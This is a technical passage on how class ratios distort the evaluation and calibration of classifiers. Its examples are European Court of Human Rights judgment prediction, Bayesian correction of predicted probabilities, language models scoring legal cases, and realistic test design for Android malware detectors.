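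The Court "communicates" many of the other applications, meaning it sends the government a summary of the facts and a list of questions. In a Hungarian case, for example, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court communicated 11,587 applications in 2025. Some communicated cases end in a settlement, some turn out to be inadmissible, and others get a judgment, often years later.

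The European Court of Human Rights decided 38,573 applications in 2025. It declared 74.1% of them inadmissible and decided 18.2% by judgment. The rest were settled or struck off the list for other reasons. The Court often joins similar applications, so 914 judgments covered the 7,011 applications decided that way. The Court's *Violations by Article and by State* lists 816 judgments with at least one violation and 80 with none. The others dealt with matters such as compensation.

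The Court counts violations by judgment, so these figures give no exact rate per application. But the Court can find a violation only in a judgment, so the rate cannot be above 18.2%. If violations were as common among the joined applications as among the judgments, the rate would be about 16%.

The best available estimate of the violation rate for communicated cases comes from *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021), which collected communicated cases in English that had ended in a judgment or a finding of inadmissibility on the merits. The court found a violation in 67% of the 509 cases in the test set for 2020.

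The table below compares the stages, using 2020 counts from the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2020*. The last three columns show how the example classifier from the first section, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90, would score at each violation rate. Medvedeva and colleagues give impossible counts for that year, with 880 violations among 762 cases, whereas the Court's report has 762 judgments with a violation.

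| Cases | Number | Violation rate | Precision | Accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided in 2020 | 39,190 | at most 4.9% | 29% | 90% | 95% |
| Applications decided in 2025 | 38,573 | at most 18.2% | 64% | 88% | 82% |
| Communicated cases decided in 2020 (sample) | 509 | 67.2% | 94% | 83% | 67% |
| Judgments in 2020, violation or none | 846 | 90.1% | 99% | 81% | 90% |
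| Judgments in 2025, violation or none | 896 | 91.1% | 99% | 81% | 91% |

The classifier beats the majority baseline only for the communicated cases and the applications of 2025.

In practice, the two rates would change from stage to stage. Most applications that fail are inadmissible, sometimes simply because they missed a deadline. A judgment without a violation concerns a complaint that passed all the earlier checks, so it is probably much harder to tell apart from a successful one. A developer who measured the true negative rate on judgments and applied it to new applications would therefore have tested the classifier on harder negatives than it would meet in use. The hospital study of bacterial infection had the opposite problem, because its test negatives were easier than those in use.

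The share of decided applications that end in a judgment also depends on the period. It was 4.9% in 2020 and 29.4% in 2024. Almost half of the applications decided by judgment in 2024 were priority complaints against Russia, which committees of three judges handled in large groups. The share can also change within a year. The European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) puts it at 13.7% in the first ten months of both 2025 and 2026, which means that it was about 28% in the last two months of 2025. With a ratio this unstable, correcting the scores afterwards would work better than matching the ratio in the test set.

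The violation rate among judgments is much steadier over time, at 90.1% in 2020 and 91.2% for all judgments from 1959 to 2020, but it varies between states. Over that period, again leaving out judgments on other matters, the Court found a violation in 2,724 of 2,833 judgments against Russia (96%) and in 61 of 120 against Sweden (51%). A balanced test set would be realistic for a lawyer who takes only Swedish cases.

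### Data sets with violation rates from 66% to 91%

Researchers usually collect their cases from HUDOC, the Court's public database. For *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) released about 11,500 cases, which they labelled "violation" if the Court had found a violation of any Article. They balanced the training set, which had cases up to 2013, to keep their models from favouring one class. The test set had 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018, and 66% of them were violations, which they describe as the approximate ratio in the database.

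Their design resembles O'Sullivan and Beel's, with the advantage that the test cases are later than the training cases. But the 66% violation rate is far below the roughly 90% in the Court's own figures for judgments. Labelling whole cases instead of single Articles cannot explain the gap, because a case counts as a violation if even one Article was violated, which raises the rate.

The main explanation seems to be the labels. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports that only 382 of the 1,024 "non-violations" in the test set were judgments that found no violation. Another 631 were inadmissible cases. Leaving out the wrongly labelled cases raises the violation rate from 66% to about 84%. In the training set, only 652 of the 3,549 non-violations were judgments that found no violation, so a set that was meant to be balanced had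 more than five violations for every such judgment.

Whether an inadmissible case should count as a non-violation depends on the question being asked. Namazov and colleagues exclude such cases because the Court has not examined the merits. A torture complaint rejected as late, for instance, is not evidence that no torture occurred. Medvedeva and colleagues count cases found inadmissible on the merits as non-violations, and regard them as the clearer ones. That seems right for an applicant who wants to know whether the complaint will succeed, for whom even a complaint rejected as late has failed. A data set that mixes inadmissible cases with judgments should at least contain them in the proportions its user will encounter.

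The mixture may also have made the task easier than it looked. The best model of Chalkidis and colleagues was a hierarchical version of BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, which processes each case fact by fact. Its reported precision and recall, averaged over the two classes, were 90.4% and 79.3%. With 1,974 violations and 1,024 non-violations, these averages imply that the model recognised about 99% of the violations and 59% (roughly 605) of the non-violations. Of the non-violations, 636 were wholly or partly inadmissible cases. The similarity between 605 and 636 could be a coincidence, but most of the non-violations in training were inadmissible cases too, so the model may have learned to recognise those and little else.

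LexGLUE, a 2022 collection of legal benchmarks, includes a test set for this court with a reported violation rate of 89.8%, close to the Court's own figures for judgments. Cleaner labels probably account for most of the difference from 66%. Chalkidis, who also worked on LexGLUE, released a newer data set with other colleagues in 2021. Namazov and colleagues found that 132 of the 135 cases labeled as non-violations in its test set were labeled correctly.

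Namazov and colleagues also built their own collection. They downloaded about 390,000 documents dated up to December 2025 and kept the 89,000 that were in English and had usable metadata. They then worked with a legal expert to filter out inadmissible cases, cases that the Court had struck out, and cases in which it had found the same Article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations.

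| Collection | Violations | Non-violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and colleagues, test set as released | 1,974 | 1,024 | 66% |
| The same test set, real non-violations only | 1,974 | 382 | 84% |
| LexGLUE, test set | | | 89.8% (reported) |
| Namazov and colleagues, full collection | 15,221 | 1,573 | 90.6% |
| The Court's own count of judgments, 1959–2020 | 19,739 | 1,893 | 91.2% |

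The remaining differences may arise because the collections cover different years and treat mixed outcomes differently. Language may also contribute. The Court publishes some judgments only in French, so an English-only collection includes too few cases against states such as France, where the violation rate is below average.

Namazov and colleagues went back to a balanced set for their experiments, testing on 168 violations and 166 non-violations. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.77. If it recognised both classes equally well, it would be right about 77% of the time at any class ratio, about 14 points below the accuracy of always predicting "violation" on their full collection. A balanced set was still a reasonable choice because their purpose was to compare methods of explaining a model's predictions.

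### The same cases before and after the decision

The facts in all the data sets in the table come from documents that the Court wrote when it decided the case. Medvedeva and colleagues tested how much this helps a model by using each case twice, once with the facts from the final document and once with the communicated case, which the Court wrote before it knew the outcome. They call the first task classification and the second forecasting.

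They tested on one year at a time, keeping that year's class ratio, and trained on earlier cases. They removed the oldest violation cases from each training set until the classes were equal, which left 1,386 training cases for the 2018 test, 1,806 for 2019 and 2,264 for 2020. They compared three models: a support vector machine (SVM), which relies on short sequences of words; a hierarchical BERT; and LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts.

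| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in test set | 309 | 311 | 342 |
| Non-violations in test set | 210 | 229 | 167 |
| **Majority baseline** | 59.5% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Classification: SVM | 78% | 79% | 62% |
| Classification: hierarchical BERT | 84% | 92% | 56% |
| Classification: LEGAL-BERT | 87% | 90% | 57% |
| Forecasting: SVM | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Forecasting: hierarchical BERT | 68% | 65% | 62% |
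| Forecasting: LEGAL-BERT | 66% | 61% | 60% |

In 2018 and 2019, the models beat the majority baseline by 18 to 34 percentage points when classifying final documents, but only by 3 to 9 points when forecasting from communicated cases. The more advanced models outperformed the SVM at classification but not at forecasting.

In 2020, every model scored below the baseline on both tasks. For forecasting, this was mostly because the baseline rose by almost ten points, while the SVM's accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%. The SVM recognised 72% of violations and 51% of non-violations that year. At those rates, it is more accurate than always predicting a violation only if the violation rate is below about 65%.

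The drop in classification has a different cause. The hierarchical BERT recognised 92% of non-violations in both 2019 and 2020, but its true positive rate fell from 93% to 38%, which a change in the class ratio cannot cause. With its 2019 rates, the model would have been about 93% accurate at the 2020 ratio. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in the length, vocabulary, format and countries of the 2020 cases, found nothing unusual, and concluded that they had to treat the year as an anomaly.

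In 2020, all three models had higher accuracy at forecasting than at classification, but lower balanced accuracy (58% to 62% for forecasting, 65% to 70% for classification). The classification models separated the two classes better, but they labelled too many cases "non-violation", which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the cases are violations.

Medvedeva and colleagues suspect that the final documents are much easier to classify in the other years because the Court's ruling affects how it writes up the facts, an effect Aletras and colleagues also suspected. They checked whether length was the reason, since the facts averaged about 2,000 words in the final documents and about 1,800 in the communicated cases. Shortening the longer texts made little difference to the SVM's results, apart from a small improvement in 2019.

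This makes length an unlikely explanation, but there are others besides the influence of the ruling. The final document includes the government's account, while the communicated case gives only the applicant's. The models' predictions may also have depended on the type of document, since some of the non-violations were inadmissible cases, whose final documents may differ in form from judgments. LEGAL-BERT could process only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, and Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening facts are generally about the procedure and the applicant. It was still right in 90% of cases in 2019, which is surprising if its predictions depended on the substance of the complaint.

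### A realistic ratio with documents from the future

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions published between 2014 and August 2023 and found only 12 that used data suitable for prediction. Most of the others took the facts from the judgments they claimed to predict.

O'Sullivan and Beel's test set has this problem despite its realistic class ratio, and so do the test sets of Chalkidis and colleagues and LexGLUE. Matching the class ratio does not correct the true positive and true negative rates, which depend on what the model reads. On the 2019 cases, the hierarchical BERT had true positive and true negative rates of 93% and 92% when it read the final documents, but 63% and 67% when it read the communicated cases. Accuracy fell from 92% to 65% even though the cases and the class ratio were identical, so a test set with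 exactly the right violation rate can still overstate accuracy by 27 points.

Medvedeva and McBride object to testing a model on judgments but not to training it on them, which might even improve it. Brabec and Machlica make the same distinction between training and testing for class ratios.

They also point out that the suitable studies report accuracies of only 56% to 79%, while many of the others report more than 90%. This fits the idea that forecasting is harder, but the comparison is rough because the suitable studies cover nine courts, whose class ratios may differ.

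Even communicated cases suit only some users. An applicant whose case is pending could use a forecast to decide whether to accept a settlement. Someone still deciding whether to apply has no communicated case, and would need a model that works from their own account or from the decisions of national courts.

More recent work with a large language model has the same limitation. In a master's thesis, *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights' Decisions*, Fernandes (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on summaries of cases from the data that Medvedeva and colleagues had released. The best version had an accuracy of 73%, a recall of 81% for violations and an F1 of 78%. These figures imply that about 59% of the test cases were violations and that the model correctly classified about 62% of the non-violations. The model was therefore about 14 points more accurate than always predicting "violation",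 a wider margin than any of the 2021 forecasts achieved. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may well do better.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. The cases date from 2019 or earlier, so GPT-4o's original training data may have included the published judgments, and the model could have learned some of the outcomes from them. The data is also artificially balanced, although Fernandes calls it "naturally balanced". It has exactly 1,299 cases of each class, and the violation judgments start only in 2016 while the non-violation judgments go back further, probably because Medvedeva and colleagues removed older violations to balance their data. A model trained on such data could partly tell the classes apart by the dates mentioned in the text.

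The texts in the test are communicated cases, which the Court writes only after it has set aside most applications. Fernandes describes them as applicants' initial petitions and proposes using the model to sort new petitions as they arrive. New petitions would differ from the test cases in both text and violation rate. Even if the model kept the same true positive and true negative rates, its precision would fall from about 75% in the test to 32% at a violation rate of 18%, and to 10% at the 2020 limit of 4.9%.

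Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting the documents for cases that are still pending, recording the model's predictions, and waiting for the Court to decide. This test would avoid most of these problems. The model could not have seen the outcomes, and if the researchers kept every case, the class ratio would be right without sampling. The drawback is that the Court can take years to decide.

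## Adjusting predicted probabilities to a different class ratio: language models on human rights cases

Lawyers often need a probability as well as a label. A 60% chance of a violation and a 95% chance both get the label "violation", but they call for different advice about a settlement. Many models can supply probabilities, but those from a model trained on balanced data are accurate only where half of the cases are violations.

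Suppose a balanced training set has 100 violations and 100 non-violations, and a certain pattern of facts appears in 40 of the violations and 60 of the non-violations. A model that learns this correctly gives such cases a 40% probability of a violation. Another court finds a violation in 900 of 1,000 cases. At the same rates, the pattern appears in 360 of the 900 violations and 60 of the 100 non-violations, so the right probability is 360 / 420, or 86%.

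### Deriving the correction

Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item is positive:

odds = [P(item | positive) / P(item | negative)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable such an item is in each class. Under prior shift it is the same in training and in use, and only the second factor, the prior odds, changes. If π₀ is the base rate in training and π the real base rate, then

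corrected odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

After balanced training, the training odds are 1:1, so the corrected odds are the predicted odds multiplied by the real prior odds. A predicted probability of 0.40 means odds of 2:3. At a 90% base rate, the prior odds are 9:1, so the corrected odds are 6:1, a probability of 0.86. A predicted probability of 0.90 means odds of 9:1. At a 1% base rate, the prior odds are 1:99, so the corrected odds are 1:11, a probability of 0.08.

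Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula and suggested training on a balanced set when the base rate is still unknown and correcting the probabilities later. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for any number of classes and already called it well known.

In logistic regression, the correction changes only the constant, because the model computes the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the item's features, and multiplying the odds adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, present this to political scientists as one of two corrections and trace it to 1970s work in epidemiology and econometrics. When the real base rate is known, they usually prefer the other correction,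 which weights the training items to match that rate. Their data on international conflict has 303,814 records, each for one pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 are wars. A researcher could train on all the wars and an equal number of peaceful records, then subtract ln(302,772 / 1,042) = 5.67 from the constant, which would change a predicted probability of war from 0.90 to 0.03.

### Moving the threshold instead

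A developer who needs only labels can leave the probabilities alone and move the threshold. To maximise accuracy, a model should label an item positive when its corrected probability is above 0.5. After balanced training, this happens when the predicted probability is above 1 − π. At a 90% base rate the threshold is therefore 0.10, and at 1% it is 0.99. The two examples get the same labels either way, since 0.40 is above 0.10 and 0.90 is below 0.99. (The relation also works in reverse, so a developer can choose a training ratio to trade one kind of error for another, but Elkan recommends training on the data as it comes and setting the threshold afterwards.)

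Saerens and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 items of each class and tested it at base rates from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the uncorrected network was right 88.5% of the time, below the majority baseline. Correcting for the true base rate raised this to 92.0%.

O'Sullivan and Beel's models might have gained in the same way. For Article 6, the correction would mean predicting "non-violation" only when the predicted probability of a violation was below about 0.09. If the probabilities were calibrated, the model would on average do at least as well as always predicting "violation", because it would predict "non-violation" only when that was the more likely outcome. It might do so very rarely.

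Neither the correction nor a new threshold changes how a model ranks items. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, makes a similar point about changing the training ratio, which in theory adds the same constant to every item's log odds. If so, balancing the training set should leave AUROC unchanged and affect labels in the same way as a new threshold.

A medical example supports this. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal patients, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the base rate in the training data,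 gave true positive and true negative rates of roughly 70% to 80%, as did balancing the training set and keeping the threshold at 0.5. AUROC was about 0.79 or 0.80 in every version.

### What balancing does to calibration

Balancing distorted the predicted probabilities in the ovarian study. The calibration intercept is the amount you must add to the predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. It was about 0.06 for the model trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, so the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. The correction formula gives an expected intercept of about ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 after balancing.

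Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, made the same comparison on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. They balanced the training sets by discarding items of the common class, by duplicating items of the rare class, or with SMOTE, which creates artificial items that lie between real ones. AUROC typically fell by 0.01 or less, while the probabilities generally became less accurate. The table compares the calibration intercepts of five of their fifteen models with the value the formula predicts, ln[π / (1 − π)].

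| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted | Discarding | Duplicating | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Sepsis survival, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
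| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Discarding items had roughly the predicted effect in all five rows, though some of the other ten models fit the prediction less well. Duplicating items and SMOTE sometimes had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a flexible model can nearly memorize the copied or artificial patients without changing its predictions for other patients much. In the last row, applying the formula after SMOTE would subtract about 3 from log odds that are only 0.36 too high, making the predictions far too low.

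*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the formula did not help after SMOTE. Liu measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by size and averages the gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin. Averaged over five data sets, the error of gradient boosting models was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction. Recalibration on held-out labelled data reduced it to 0.026. Liu suggests that the formula failed because SMOTE changes the items within the rare class, so the shift is no longer a pure prior shift. That is plausible, but gradient boosting models had an error of 0.082 without any balancing, so the formula had little to correct.

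Discarding items harmed predictions the most in Liu's tests. On a data set with 70 negatives for each positive, it raised the average error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets, which had about 50 items, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But drawing a balanced random sample is the same as discarding negatives at random, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of size and class ratio. A model that learned nothing from a balanced set would predict about 0.5 for every item, and its error would be about 0.49 at this data set's base rate of 1.4%.

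Researchers who use SMOTE rarely check for such damage. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it covered.

### Two language models read 200 cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) shows how a prior can be wrong when a model has no training set for the task. In the study, the large language models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases from the LexGLUE test set. Violations make up 89.8% of that test set, but Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, sampled 100 violations and 100 non-violations because accuracy and calibration are hard to interpret when one class is rare.

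Each model gave a probability of a violation for the whole case and a score between 0 and 1 for each paragraph of facts. Saka then tested a proposal from the product literature to treat the paragraphs as separate pieces of evidence and combine their scores mathematically. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
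|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the whole case | 0.830 (0.77–0.88) | 0.851 (0.80–0.90) | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Combined paragraph scores | 0.816 (0.76–0.87) | 0.783 (0.72–0.84) | 0.457 | 0.463 |

Combining the scores did not improve the ranking. The language models also did not clearly beat a simple word-frequency model, which had an AUROC of 0.837 when Saka averaged its paragraph scores. The intervals for GPT-5.5 overlap slightly, but we cannot tell from this whether combining made its ranking worse. A paired comparison would be more precise, because both methods scored the same 200 cases.

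Calibration got worse, with the error for Opus 4.8 rising from about 0.16 to 0.46. Averaging its paragraph scores gave an error of 0.160, so the increase came from the way the scores were combined.

### The formula pushes the other way

Saka attributes the damage to a prior mismatch. The combination uses the 89.8% violation rate of the training data, while the sample has 50%, and Saka writes that this ends up "dragging posterior probabilities toward the majority class", which is violations. The mismatch is real, but Saka's own formula moves most scores in the opposite direction. With b = 0.898 and pᵢ as the score of paragraph i, it is

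combined odds = [b / (1 − b)] × the product, over all paragraphs, of { [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)] }

The prior odds b / (1 − b) are about 8.8. The formula multiplies by these odds once but divides by them once for every paragraph, so any paragraph scoring below 0.898 counts as evidence against a violation.

Dividing by 8.8 makes sense for the word-frequency model, which learned from data with about that ratio of violations to non-violations. The language models had no such training data. A score of 0.7 from them presumably means the paragraph points towards a violation, so twenty paragraphs with that score should make a violation look likely. The formula instead gives odds of about 39 billion to one against a violation.

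Saka's worked example has the same problem. Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs of one case scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.791. Five of the scores were below 0.898, and the formula produced a 0.121 probability of a violation, although the Court found one. Saka correctly explains that several paragraphs in the applicant's favour counted against a violation. Elsewhere, Saka reports that multiplying about 25 such ratios gave 96% of cases a probability of exactly 0.000.

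The balanced sample makes the direction of the error harder to see. A method that gives every case a probability near 0 has a calibration error of about 0.5 on a balanced set, and so does one that gives every case a probability near 1. On the full test set, the error would be about 0.90 for the method with probabilities near 0 and about 0.10 for the other.

Setting b to 0.5 would not fix the formula, because the formula treats paragraphs of the same story as independent evidence. Twenty paragraphs that each score 0.7 would then give odds of 23 million to one in favour of a violation. The word-frequency model has the same problem, even though 0.898 is a suitable prior for it. On the full test set, the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.111 when Saka averaged the paragraph scores and 0.222 with the formula. Predicting 0.898 for every case would have given an error of 0.092.

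(The combined scores in the table also drew on Dempster–Shafer fusion, another way of pooling evidence, which Saka found unsafe and removed from later tests. The formula may therefore not account for the whole rise in calibration error.)

### What the balanced sample can show

A balanced sample is fine for measuring ranking by AUROC, and here it also saved work. The full test set has only about 102 non-violations, and the sample includes 100 of them. Reading the other 800 cases, almost all of them violations, would have multiplied the work by five.

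The balanced sample cannot show how well calibrated the language models would be in use. If a model were perfectly calibrated at the real ratio, 90% of the cases it gave a probability of 0.90 would be violations. In the balanced sample, the odds of a violation among those cases fall from 9 to 9 / 8.8, so only about 51% of them are violations and the model looks badly overconfident. The reported error of 0.158 for Opus 4.8 therefore applies to a court that finds a violation half the time, and so does any accuracy measured in the sample.

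Saka did use all 1,000 cases to test a system that decides the easy cases and leaves the rest to a person. The language models had scored only the balanced sample, so this test used the word-frequency model. An untuned version decided 29% of the cases and was right in 85.9% of those, which is less accurate than always answering "violation" on the whole test set. The tuned version was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, but it decided only 14%. Saka also set a minimum accuracy for each class, and acknowledges that the system missed the minimum for non-violations in 46% of random splits of the data.

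### When the correction fails

The formula requires the real base rate, which at this court depends on the stage of the case. If a model calibrated on balanced data predicts a violation with probability 0.70, the corrected probability is 0.96 at the 91.1% violation rate of judgments in 2025, 0.83 at the 67.2% rate of communicated cases in 2020, and at most 0.34 for applications decided in 2025.

When the real base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. They start with the training base rate, correct every prediction, average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. In their artificial data, it settled within five rounds. The estimates averaged 14.7% when the true rate was 10% and 85.6% when it was 90%, close enough to achieve most of the possible gain in accuracy.

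Both the formula and this estimate assume that the original probabilities were calibrated at the training base rate. A language model that has never trained on the task has no such rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes the model's average prediction on unlabelled examples. The paper tests this on Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options supplied by the user. With this substitute, the method of Saerens and colleagues lowered Jev's calibration error under shifted class ratios by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but made no significant difference on three other tasks. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much more.

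Even perfect calibration in training does not help if the items within a class have changed. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients differ from the sample partly because they seek medical care and get tested, and adjusting the constant cannot remove that difference. One remedy is to draw the comparison group from people who had the same test and were healthy, though the results then apply only to people who would take the test.

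A model trained on this court's judgments has a similar problem with new applications. Lowering the base rate to 18% would account for the larger number of applications that fail, but most of those are inadmissible, and the model would never have seen inadmissible applications in training.

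## Android malware: a fixed ratio for testing, a chosen ratio for training

An Android malware detector labels apps as malware or goodware (harmless apps). By 2018, published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that many such scores were inflated because researchers tested on too high a proportion of malware or mixed apps from different years. One well-known detector had an F1 of 0.91 in a conventional test and 0.58 in a realistic one.

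Under their approach, the share of malware in the test set must match researchers' estimate of the real-world share, but developers can train on whatever share works best. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) kept this distinction in an extended *TESSERACT* and repeated the experiments on twice as many apps (259,230 from 2014 to 2018).

### Where the 10% comes from

There is no official count of malicious Android apps, so Pendlebury and colleagues gathered several estimates. Malware's share of Android apps was about 6% according to a large security company, about 8% in a measurement study, and 6% to 10% in Google's 2017 security report. The share was 18.8% in AndroZoo, a research collection that then held more than eight million apps. They settled on 10% as a rough average and let the share vary between 8% and 12% from month to month. Kan and colleagues kept the 10% but warned against treating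 it as a universal benchmark.

The estimate depends on what counts as malware. Pendlebury and colleagues used VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus programs, and counted an app as malware if at least four flagged it and as goodware if none did. They left out apps with one to three flags, about 13% of AndroZoo. These are probably the hardest apps to classify, and a detector in use would have to classify them too, so the test is likely to be somewhat too easy even if the ratio is right.

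The malware ratio also depends on where the apps come from. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, drew a uniform sample of roughly 27,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 and found 206 malicious ones, or 0.8%. They still built their recommended data set with 10% malware, for consistency and because they had no better source, though they acknowledge the 10% figure may be out of date. For a detector that scans only Google Play, the 0.8% from their own sample looks like the better guide.

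The difference greatly affects precision. Drebin, a detector that Kan and colleagues trained on apps from 2014, caught about 7,300 malicious apps over the next four years and raised 3,201 false alarms, for a precision of 70%. If malware made up 0.8% of apps and Drebin's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would be 14%.

### Three rules, and what happens when researchers break them

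Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
- Within each test period, malware and goodware must come from the same dates. (The same should hold in training.)
- The malware share in the test set must be close to the estimated real share.

They tested how breaking these rules affected the results of two detectors. Drebin is a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, and it uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and it uses patterns in how an app's functions call each other. The table gives their F1 scores. The last row, added here for comparison, is the F1 of a classifier that labels every app as malware.

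| Detector and dates | Test 10%, train 10% | Test 10%, train 90% | Test 90%, train 10% | Test 90%, train 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Drebin, tested on older apps | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Drebin, classes from different dates | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| **Drebin, trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16** | **0.58** | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
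| MaMaDroid, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MaMaDroid, tested on older apps | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| MaMaDroid, classes from different dates | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| **MaMaDroid, trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16** | **0.32** | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Always "malware" | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Cross-validation breaks the rule on training dates. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set. The detector then recognises their relatives in the test set, including those from families that would not yet have existed when a real detector was trained. This raises Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.91 with the malware share at 10% throughout.

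The two classes need the same dates because a detector can otherwise use date as a substitute for class. If the malware is from 2014 and the goodware from 2016, a detector can do well by looking for functions that Android introduced in 2015, without learning anything about malicious behaviour. Mismatched dates raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 experiments, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger data set that Kan and colleagues used. The mismatch can therefore make a score misleadingly low as well as misleadingly high. A plausible explanation is that differences in date help a detector only if they relate to class in the same way in training and testing.

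The share of malware in the test set can have the largest effect on the score. When MaMaDroid is trained on 90% malware, its F1 is 0.30 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.96 on one with 90%, with the apps in the correct time order in both cases. The 0.96 is barely above the 0.95 that labeling every app as malware would score. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware, where labeling every app as malware would score 0.92.

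When MaMaDroid was trained on 10% malware, however, the same change in the test set raised its F1 only from 0.32 to 0.33. Recall does not depend on the test ratio, and F1 cannot exceed 2 × recall / (1 + recall). This version of MaMaDroid had an average recall of 0.20, so its F1 could not exceed 0.33 at any test ratio. An unrealistic test set inflates F1 most for a detector that catches nearly all malware but raises many false alarms.

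To split the data by time, Pendlebury and colleagues dated apps by a timestamp in the program file. Chow and colleagues consider this timestamp unreliable because attackers can change it and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. They recommend using the date an app appeared in its store. When they trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its average F1 ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year. A single split can therefore give a high score by chance, so they recommend repeating the test over several years.

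### How more malware in training moves the boundary

Pendlebury and colleagues illustrate the effect of the share of malware in the training set with a drawing of a linear support vector machine with two features. Each app is a point in the plane, and the detector is a straight line with every point on one side labeled "malware". The two groups of points overlap, so any line misclassifies some of them. If only 10% of the training points are malware, the line that makes the fewest errors leaves much of the overlap on the goodware side. At 90% malware, misclassifying goodware adds few errors in total, so the line moves deep into the goodware. The test points stay the same throughout.

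A simplified version puts numbers on this. Let each app have a single suspicion score, which follows a bell curve in each class with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for goodware and 1.5 for malware. The cut-off that minimises training errors is

0.75 + ln(goodware / malware in training) / 1.5

The table applies the cut-offs to 1,000 test apps, of which 100 are malware.

| Malware share in training | Cut-off | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
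|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.21 | 24 | 12 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 77 | 204 | 27% |
| 90% | −0.71 | 99 | 686 | 13% |

Training with the real share of malware gives the fewest total errors, 88, against 227 for balanced training. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore advise matching the share of malware in training to the share expected in testing if the aim is to maximise accuracy. But missing malware may do more harm than raising a false alarm, and then a developer may prefer a higher share of malware in training.

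### Choosing the training share

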